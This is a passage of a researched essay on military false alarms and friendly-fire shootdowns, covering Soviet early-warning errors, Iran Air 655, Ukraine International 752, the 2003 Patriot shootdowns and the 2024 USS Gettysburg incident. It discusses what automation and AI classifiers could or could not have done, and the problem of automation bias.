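3. The leaders may issue a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. In peacetime, the missile forces cannot carry one out.
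4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to order a launch.

The 1983 alarm seems to have reached the General Staff, but Podvig found no evidence that officers there considered acting on it. Hendrickx, in *EKS*, thinks higher commanders could well have called off the alarm when the ground radars failed to confirm it. The 1995 alarm reached the second step if Yeltsin was telling the truth, and nobody has suggested that it reached the third.

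Other Soviet errors support Podvig's argument. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The program produced a false warning of a Chinese missile attack, which reached the General Staff. The warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system treated a calibration trajectory as a real missile. Neither error set off the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed.

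Podvig's case has weak points. It relies heavily on retired insiders and on procedures that describe what leaders were supposed to do. He acknowledges that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, and Blair believed that this became central to Soviet strategy. The preliminary command was also serious, because it could have given a reserve command post conditional authority to launch. If leaders had issued it during a crisis, a second error would have been much more dangerous.

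The procedure may also have changed. Russia's published doctrine of 2020 allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that these statements are partly meant to keep opponents guessing. The Tundra series of warning satellites is still incomplete. *Early warning*, a status page on Russia's forces, estimates that four may have been working in January 2026 and that reliable detection requires about ten.

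Neither alarm seems to have come close to causing a launch. Petrov's judgment was still valuable, because he could not know what his superiors would do, and a confirmed warning would have given them a harder decision.

### What an AI classifier might have done

The alignment of sun, clouds and satellite in 1983 may have been the first of its kind since the system entered service, so a classifier trained on the system's earlier data would have had few or no examples to learn from. Given only the brightness and position of each spot, it would probably have made the same mistake as the original software. A classifier that compared successive images could have detected that the spots were not moving like missiles, but the simpler American test did this without AI.

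A classifier trained today would very likely recognise this kind of glint, because Soviet and Russian satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, giving engineers a detailed record of natural infrared light. Engineers could not infer from this how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar case.

We can only speculate about whether an AI would have reasoned, as Petrov did, that nobody starts a war with five missiles. A classifier given only images has no information about strategy. A current language model could easily produce the argument, but its training data probably includes accounts of Petrov's decision, so asking it about 1983 would mostly test recall. Researchers would learn more by testing it on an invented alarm with a cause absent from that data.

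In the 1995 case, the main limit was the radar data. If the measurements could not distinguish a Black Brant from a Trident, no classifier using them alone could have done so. A program designed to recognize only military missiles would have had to label the rocket as one of them. A better program would have reported both possibilities and taken account of the 606 earlier research launches from Andøya. With the satellite reports and Norway's notice, it could have found the harmless explanation in seconds. But someone would have had to enter the notice into the system, and it is uncertain whether anyone would have, since officials had failed to get the same notice to the radar crew.

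Podvig argues that Soviet false alarms did so little harm partly because the warning equipment had a poor reputation. Crews expected faults and looked for them. A crew whose classifier had been right for ten years would have much less reason to look, even if the next alarm came from something the classifier had never encountered.

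## Two airliners shot down under time pressure, 1988 and 2020

Petrov and the American crews doubted what their screens showed, and nobody launched a missile. Two air-defence crews who were expecting an attack were less sceptical, and in both cases a person chose to fire. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. On 8 January 2020 the crew of an Iranian missile launcher near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176.

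### The last seven minutes of Iran Air 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded its own data, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared with what the crew reported in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

That morning the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its captain, Will Rogers, had reason to expect aircraft as well. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to the airfield at Bandar Abbas the week before, other fighters had taken off from there during a battle in April, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Airliners shared the airfield with the air force. Flight 655 took off from there 27 minutes late, on a route that led towards the ship.

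The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time and the distances in nautical miles (1.85 km).

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code and calls the aircraft an F-14 |
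| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | Late in this minute, a coordinator begins reporting a descent |
| 06:54:05 | 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

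Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent more than a minute of that time waiting after the aircraft had come within 20 miles. By the end, he had almost no time left to decide, because Iran's air-launched Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles and the ship's own defences worked less well against anything closer than 10.

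### How the airliner became an F-14

Aircraft answer IFF queries in several modes. Mode II is for military aircraft, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, with code 6760, throughout its flight. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

The reply was probably real but came from another aircraft. The supervisor was using a separate IFF panel that picked up replies only from one chosen distance, called the range gate. Selecting an aircraft set the gate at its position, but the gate did not move with the aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the gate stayed on the airfield while the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals beyond the horizon,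 so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply.

In sensor fusion terms, this was a mistake in matching a report to an object. Aegis made the match correctly, and its file for the airliner never contained a Mode II code. The supervisor made the mistake on a panel where the operator had to do the matching by hand.

The military code appeared only once, but by then another operator had tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens. The screens also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the airway, yet Rogers considered its position suspicious. When an officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark, but nobody followed it up.

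Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the false F-14 report was not critical, because the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy without it. The task force's orders labelled every aircraft coming from Iran that way, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf region each week. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report had produced a "positive, authoritative identification", and ordered a correction to the labelling rule. Crist's reading fits the crew's behaviour better, because they stopped asking what the aircraft was once they believed it was an F-14. They might have kept asking if it had remained unidentified.

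A change of track number may have added to the confusion. Aegis first assigned the airliner track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, assigned it 4131. The software correctly matched the two tracks and kept 4131. Three minutes later, a British destroyer assigned the discarded number, 4474, to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, though it never went much above 385.

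Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because the number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. But anyone still asking about 4474 would have received data on the wrong aircraft. Nobody can exclude this, because the recordings did not capture what Rogers and the two officers beside him called up on their consoles. The matching speeds suggest a mix-up, but they don't prove that the number misled anyone who influenced the decision.

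### Climbing or descending

Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. But the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed track data over the ship's voice circuit, reported that it was descending toward the ship. Three other crew members agreed, though they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

Altitude did not appear on the large screens. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, somebody had to read a number on a small console display, remember it and compare it with the next reading. Rogers relied on an air-defence adviser for this. The adviser sat directly in front of such a display but passed on the coordinator's reports without looking at it, and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them."

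After the hearings closed, Fogarty brought in a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the mismatch. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 would probably be descending. Fogarty also offered a more ordinary explanation. The coordinator may have called out the shrinking distance and others heard it as altitude, or the coordinator may have swapped the two numbers.

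The evidence isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, partly because the witnesses' memories were unreliable. Several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. One of them associated that altitude with a distance of six miles, but Fogarty matched it to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, so this witness was remembering the wreckage as it fell.

The crew had good reason to expect an attack and so to lower their threshold for firing. Scenario fulfilment is a separate error, in which an expectation also changes how people read the evidence. The crew's expectation made them suspicious and also led to the report that the aircraft was diving, so they counted it twice when they treated that report as further evidence.

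Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted it. The timing favours Crowe. Investigators put only 20 to 30 seconds between the first such report and the decision to fire, and the coordinator's own testimony implies a shorter gap. The ship had announced its intention to fire about three minutes earlier. A correct report might have mattered more than the false one did. Hearing that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet and climbing would have given Rogers the best available reason to keep waiting, though not a conclusive one, because Crowe judged that an aircraft at that height could still have attacked.

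Stress and the way Rogers had staffed the air-defence posts both contributed. He had moved the most trusted air-defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, and left the ship's air-defence coordination to someone who had learned the job only by doing it. The adviser also had to handle radio traffic with headquarters. The petty officer thought the coordinator was a weak leader, took over informally, and was shouting by the end. This arrangement removed a check the crew would normally have had.

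The frigate Sides was also tracking the airliner, and its captain judged it no threat. He saw that it was at 11,000 feet and giving off no fighter radar signals, and he noted that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. Some of the frigate's operators had already identified it as an Iranian civil flight. The crew had an easier job because the aircraft was not flying towards them and they were not in the gun battle, but the data were good enough for a calmer crew to judge the aircraft correctly.

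### Criticism of the official account

The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 mph, diving, and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found it was slower, climbing, and inside the corridor. In giving the government's public account, Crowe had repeated the crew's mistakes. His version resembles the ship's report that day, which put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots (512 mph).

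Before the findings came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaks that blamed the sailors, not Aegis. The published report was less critical of the sailors and found no negligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, it faulted one officer for not adequately checking information before passing it to Rogers. In a memo printed with the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the defense secretary also ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported.

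The inquiry was not independent, because Crist's command was responsible for the operation and Crist appointed Fogarty from its own staff. It did publish some awkward facts. The Vincennes warned the aircraft that it was approaching a warship in international waters, but according to one line in the findings, the ship entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. The airliner's silence was also weak evidence of hostility since, in Fogarty's view, its pilots were probably not listening to the emergency channel and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

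Crowe defended Rogers on the grounds that the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the battle. Few airliners could meet that standard. The Aegis data showed a steady climb and no military code, which suggested that the aircraft was not joining the battle, but the crew did not pass this information on to Rogers.

### The misaligned launcher near Tehran

In 2020 the error began with how the equipment was set up. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq at about two in the morning and expected retaliation, but kept Tehran's main airport open. It had stationed a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles, west of the capital. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, later said that the air-defence network had warned its units several times that night of incoming cruise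 missiles.

The crew had not aligned the launcher correctly with north. Iran's first report put the error at 107 degrees, according to Binnie (2020), and its final report gave 105. World of Aviation gives the airliner's true heading as 309 degrees, roughly north-west. The launcher would have displayed

309 + 107 − 360 = 56 degrees,

which is roughly north-east. An airliner that had just left Tehran therefore seemed to be flying in from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. (Binnie noticed that the Iranian report had 52 degrees in its text and 56 on its map, a difference too small to matter.)

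The most detailed outside analysis is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Its investigators had classified intelligence but no access to the launcher, its recordings or the crew. They accepted that the launcher was probably misaligned and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, but not that the misalignment explained the shootdown, because it changed only the aircraft's apparent direction. The aircraft's speed and climb should still have looked normal for an airliner, although the investigators did not know how precisely the Tor-M1 displayed altitude.

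The Canadians also doubted Iran's account of how the error arose. Iran said that the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54, misaligned it, and left it on standby until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. A move that short would not normally require realignment, and standby makes little sense for a unit on the highest alert. If the launcher was operating all along, four other airliners had flown past it after 04:54, each appearing to come from Iraq, and its commanders should have noticed. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the air-defence force was competent, and the Canadians had no record of any conversation about those four flights.

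The misalignment would also have defeated some of the usual safeguards. Crews of older systems sometimes mark civil air lanes on their radar displays, but this display would have shown the airliner far from its lane. IFF might not have helped either, since Russian equipment may use a different radio band from civil transponders. The launcher's camera might have picked out the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, but nobody outside Iran knows whether the operator tried it.

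### The unanswered call

Iran's procedure required the operator to get approval from a coordination centre before firing. According to Iran's report, the operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 and tried to report it at 06:14:19, but the message never reached the centre. The operator fired 20 seconds later without an answer. The missile exploded beside the airliner at 06:14:56, and the operator fired a second missile at 06:15:09.

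Hajizadeh said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but the timeline shows 43 seconds between detection and launch. Missile specialists told the Canadians that an operator could probably stop a missile from hitting after launch by cutting its radar guidance, which would have allowed up to 17 more seconds. The operator was still under time pressure, because a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would cross the Tor-M1's firing range of 12 to 16 km in about 50 to 65 seconds.

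Hajizadeh blamed an overloaded network or jamming for the failed call. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, though they could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. They also pointed out that an outage should have affected other launchers.

Under the rules, an operator who got no answer could not fire. But a crew expecting an attack may take a dead line as a sign that one has begun, much as NORAD's procedures once treated the loss of a sensor. Overload is also most likely on the nights when crews most need advice. The military had cleared the flight to start its engines about twenty minutes before the shootdown, but there is no sign that anyone told the launcher's crew. Notice of the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch had also failed to reach the people watching the radar.

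After three days of denials, Iran called the shootdown human error. Its civil aviation authority wrote that the misalignment had "initiated a hazard chain", according to DW. The final report again blamed misidentification by the air-defence unit, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The report treated the military's conduct as outside its scope, so it did not examine the crew's training or why their commanders missed the error. The Canadians had information that the operator might have been an instructor on the Tor-M1, which would make lack of training a poor explanation.

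An Ontario court reached a harsher conclusion in May 2021, finding that the missile launches were probably intentional. Iran did not defend the case, so no one challenged the evidence against it. The Canadian investigators, who had good reason to be hard on Iran, reported a month later that they had found no evidence of premeditation.

### Whether more automation would have prevented them

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis's computers had been his only source of information. The 1988 shootdown makes a fairly strong case for more automation. A program comparing successive altitudes would have shown a steady climb, and a range gate that followed the selected aircraft would not have picked up the airfield. Fogarty and Crowe recommended both kinds of improvement. The published findings describe just one automatic identification rule, which labelled aircraft as enemies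 only if they flew faster than 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's speed.

All of this would have corrected what Rogers heard, but he would still have had to decide whether to fire. Some of his reasons for firing were true. The aircraft had come from a military airfield during a battle, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. An automatic classifier would have had to weigh the same facts. If its designers had copied the standing orders, it would also have started by treating anything from Iran as an enemy. Automatic classification has also led to errors, including in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

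For Flight 752, automating the decision on the launcher alone would probably have made things worse. A program using the same false direction could have reached the same conclusion in far less than 43 seconds. Automating the *check* would have been much more useful. At a distance of 10 km, a 105-degree error moves an aircraft's apparent position by

2 × 10 × sin(52.5°) ≈ 16 km.

A program comparing the launcher's tracks with civil radar would almost certainly have detected the error. It would have needed only one airliner to compare and a few seconds of working communication, at any time once the error had arisen and the launcher's radar was on. A person looking at the same two radar pictures could also have noticed it.

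Iran could also have fitted its launchers with a lock that prevented firing without an approval code. That would have saved Flight 752, but an enemy could then have disabled the launchers by cutting their communication link. Closing the airport for the night would have protected the airliners without weakening the air defences.

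## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In Iraq in 2003, the first error came from the computers, unlike on the Vincennes, where the crew reported a descent while the ship's computers recorded a climb. Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range missiles, twice misidentified a friendly jet as an enemy missile. Both times a battery fired, and three airmen died in total. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. In the same weeks, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably stopped all of them.

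### What the software did and what it left to the crew

A Patriot battery had a radar, several launchers and a control van, where an officer and an assistant sat side by side. According to the army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the radar and its computers detected an object, classified it, identified it as friendly, hostile or unknown, and tracked it. A battalion command post with two more operators linked the batteries to one another and to the air force.

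The software classified the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. To do this, it compared the object's flight with stored profiles and factored in whether the object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

The battery could then fire either in semi-automatic mode, which required an operator to authorise the shot (a human in the loop), or in automatic mode, which fired unless an operator stopped it (a human only on the loop). John Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a US system built to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, because the lower atmosphere is full of friendly aircraft and ambiguous objects.

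When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because engaging a ballistic missile involved too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one. By 2003, batteries could run in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the software's label for an object partly determined how much people judged it for themselves. If the software labelled a jet as a ballistic missile, the battery could launch an interceptor that nobody had separately approved.

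### A Tornado labelled as an anti-radiation missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend. The best public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry.

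The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The aircraft's descent happened to fit the software's criteria for that label, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the label, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might well have disabled both modes.

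The crew had few other ways to check the track. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to the wider air picture, which might have identified the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The board says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when it was classified as a missile. Even a short delay could have helped, because the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

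The US inquiry found no negligence. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed a battery to defend itself against an anti-radiation missile.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* said the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi.

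StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody could have stopped a launch, but a short item on a military news site is not enough to establish the claim.

The National Interest's *U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles* quotes a history of the air campaign in which pilots dropped decoys, manoeuvred hard and called for help to break Patriot radar locks on their aircraft.

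### An F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the engagement software in automatic mode. A battery could then fire only after someone had returned a launcher to "ready".

Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from a mission over central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the battalion command post classified the track as one too. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile heading for its own position. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command post ordered a launch, and one battery fired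 two missiles, shooting down one of the jets and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account of the order. The officer at the command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, also describes an order to ready the launchers followed by an automated launch. Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion until shortly before the shootdown and relied on unnamed army sources for the event itself.

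If Hawley and Riggs are right, the second look failed because the officer did not know the batteries' mode or had forgotten it. Under the standby rule, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

The accounts also disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command says the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says radar interference had created a track where there was no object. The interceptor flew there, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Riggs's sources said the crew could have pressed a key to see whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. That check would have exposed a jet mistaken for a missile, but a false track might have shown a missile's speed. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not replay the event.

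On either account, agreement between the batteries was poor evidence, because they used the same kind of radar and software and interference could have affected several of them at once. The operators treated the agreement as independent confirmation when it was a shared-cause failure.

About 100 miles to the south, a third battery saw the other F/A-18's classification change from unknown target to ballistic missile. According to Riggs, its officers had an order to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They were farther from the supposed missile and had more time.

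### Both columns of the record

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Its count of missiles and sorties makes up most of the table below.

| Objects | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi ballistic missiles threatening areas Patriot defended | 9 | Crews engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success |
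| Iraqi Seersucker cruise missiles that flew low | 2 | Patriot did not stop them |
| Flights by coalition aircraft | About 41,000 | Patriot shot down two aircraft, killing three people |

None of the nine ballistic missiles killed anyone or caused any damage. Army commanders told Riggs that the first interception had protected 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), the analyst Victoria Samson objects that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991. The Defense Science Board partly disagrees, because the missiles' short range and the need to hit possible chemical warheads at high altitude made interception harder. Samson also faults Patriot over the cruise missiles, though the board notes that Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles.

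Two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot batteries, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, even though Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The share was high because friendly flights outnumbered ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one. With only nine missiles to engage, keeping mistaken engagements to 1% of the total would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights.

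### Supervising a machine that is nearly always right

After the war, the general in charge of the army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the army about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a member of the official investigation later said the paper had predicted everything that happened.

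Hawley found that Patriot crews had a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify objects, but operators heard little about this. They trained largely on fixed drills, which tested whether they could follow a procedure and rarely included a wrong label for them to catch. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists have also studied this tendency in laboratories.

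Better training would solve only part of the problem. An operator who directs every step has to keep track of what is in the sky, while one who supervises software can go for hours without needing to. When an alarm comes, the supervisor has only seconds to work out what is there. The US had up to 40 batteries in the field for 30 days, which works out to one mistaken launch for every 600 battery-days. At that rate, a crew could serve for more than a year in wartime without seeing one. Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

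Blind trust in the system explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. Riggs watched false missile tracks appear in Kuwait before the invasion, and once a contractor ran into the command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. A battery in Jordan had seen the same problem, but nobody warned the units in Kuwait. By April, the battalion's crews knew their screens could be wrong, but they were persuaded by a track that several batteries reported, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on one of their own positions. Riggs's sources said it resembled none of the false tracks they had seen.

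The next day, the crew of the battery that had fired saw tracks of fifteen ballistic missiles on screen at once and lost contact with the command post. They had authority to shoot, but the officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, so holding fire was the right decision, but it would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

More scepticism from the Patriot operators would also have done little to protect the Tornado's crew unless the operators had other information to check the system's classification against. They had sent an IFF query and received no reply, and they lacked the data link that might have shown them a friendly flight.

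### How much of this the short window required

The case for automating defense against ballistic missiles is strong. A missile traveling at three times the speed of sound covers about 10 km in ten seconds, and several may arrive together. Hawley accepts that operators could be overwhelmed in a mass attack if they insisted on approving each shot. The Defense Science Board judged that heavy missile attacks would need largely automatic operation.

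During the war in Iraq, only nine missiles arrived over 30 days, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. A battery could have used automatic mode during a mass attack and semi-automatic mode the rest of the time, if its crew had enough warning to switch.

The argument is weaker for the Tornado. The Patriot crew thought they were defending themselves against an anti-radiation missile, and the British board estimated that they had about a minute to respond. A day later, an F-16 hit a Patriot radar with such a missile, damaging the radar but causing no casualties. Another hit could cause casualties, and losing the radar could leave nearby troops exposed to ballistic missiles. Even so, a wrong label could kill two people, so the crew needed stronger evidence than a broad flight profile and a missing IFF reply.

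### What changed afterwards

The air force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded to the F/A-18's loss by barring the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get that permission. No more missiles came, so the batteries never had to request permission to engage one under the new rule. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions remained in force.

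The Defense Science Board wanted better IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and data links that let different systems share tracks. It also recommended changing Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control. The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check with a ground or air controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

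The army then developed a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct problems from the war. Alongside it, the army tried out a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level, because two people in a van could no longer follow everything that mattered. During the operational test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent, and army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more skill than standard training provided.

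By 2017, the army had added more oversight of firing decisions. Instructors used cases like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's labels. Perhaps the most important change, in Hawley's view, was the acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became experts, and similar mistakes recurred when tests departed from the script.

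Patriot has since faced much larger missile attacks, which are the best case for automatic operation. On 23 June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. US and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated the attack without American or Qatari casualties, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* (2025) reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the defense the largest single launch of Patriot interceptors in US history.

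Less is public about 2026. CENTCOM (2026) announced that US forces had intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles on 5 June, and Warrior Maven's *Layered Missile Defenses Intercept IRGC Ballistic Missile Attack on U.S. Forces* notes that the command did not say which interceptors it used against a later attack. Friendly fire remained a danger, since Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es in March. The announcements report successful intercepts, but not how often Patriot's software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile or how often a crew caught the mistake.

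## Friendly aircraft shot down and a drone missed, 2024 to 2026

In 2003, Patriot's software mislabeled objects on its screens. On the cruiser USS Gettysburg in December 2024, the data that should have identified two returning US Navy jets did not reach the people who needed it, and the operators on duty did not know their equipment was faulty. The ship fired at both jets, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Both crews survived. Fourteen months later, on the second day of the war pitting Iran against the United States and Israel, an Iranian drone struck an American outpost in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. The next morning, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters.

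### Two missiles in about a minute

The Gettysburg, like the Vincennes, used a combat system from the Aegis family. It directed air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman's group, which was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking shipping. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the group had launched its first strikes on Yemen only hours earlier. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

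Commanders then switched more of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets came back, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe all friendly aircraft had landed.

At 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December (early on 22 December in the Red Sea), the ship fired a missile at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. Its two airmen assumed the missile was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

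About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18F saw another missile turn towards them. They accelerated, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The aircrew saw the missile's motor burn out, while the Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy’s investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* says the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

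The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. A Navy investigation, released in redacted form in December 2025, found that several information sources that could have revealed the mistake were working badly that night. The table draws on TWZ, Air Force Times and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

| Source | What it normally provides | Its condition that night |
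|---|---|---|
| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Faulty, after repeated intermittent failures |
| Link 16, a radio data network | Positions and identities that ships and aircraft report about themselves | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
| The cruiser's main radar | A continuous track of each aircraft | Reduced coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots |
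| E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft | A second view from above | Radar fault |

The cruiser also changed its watch while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know the IFF system had malfunctioned, so the jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

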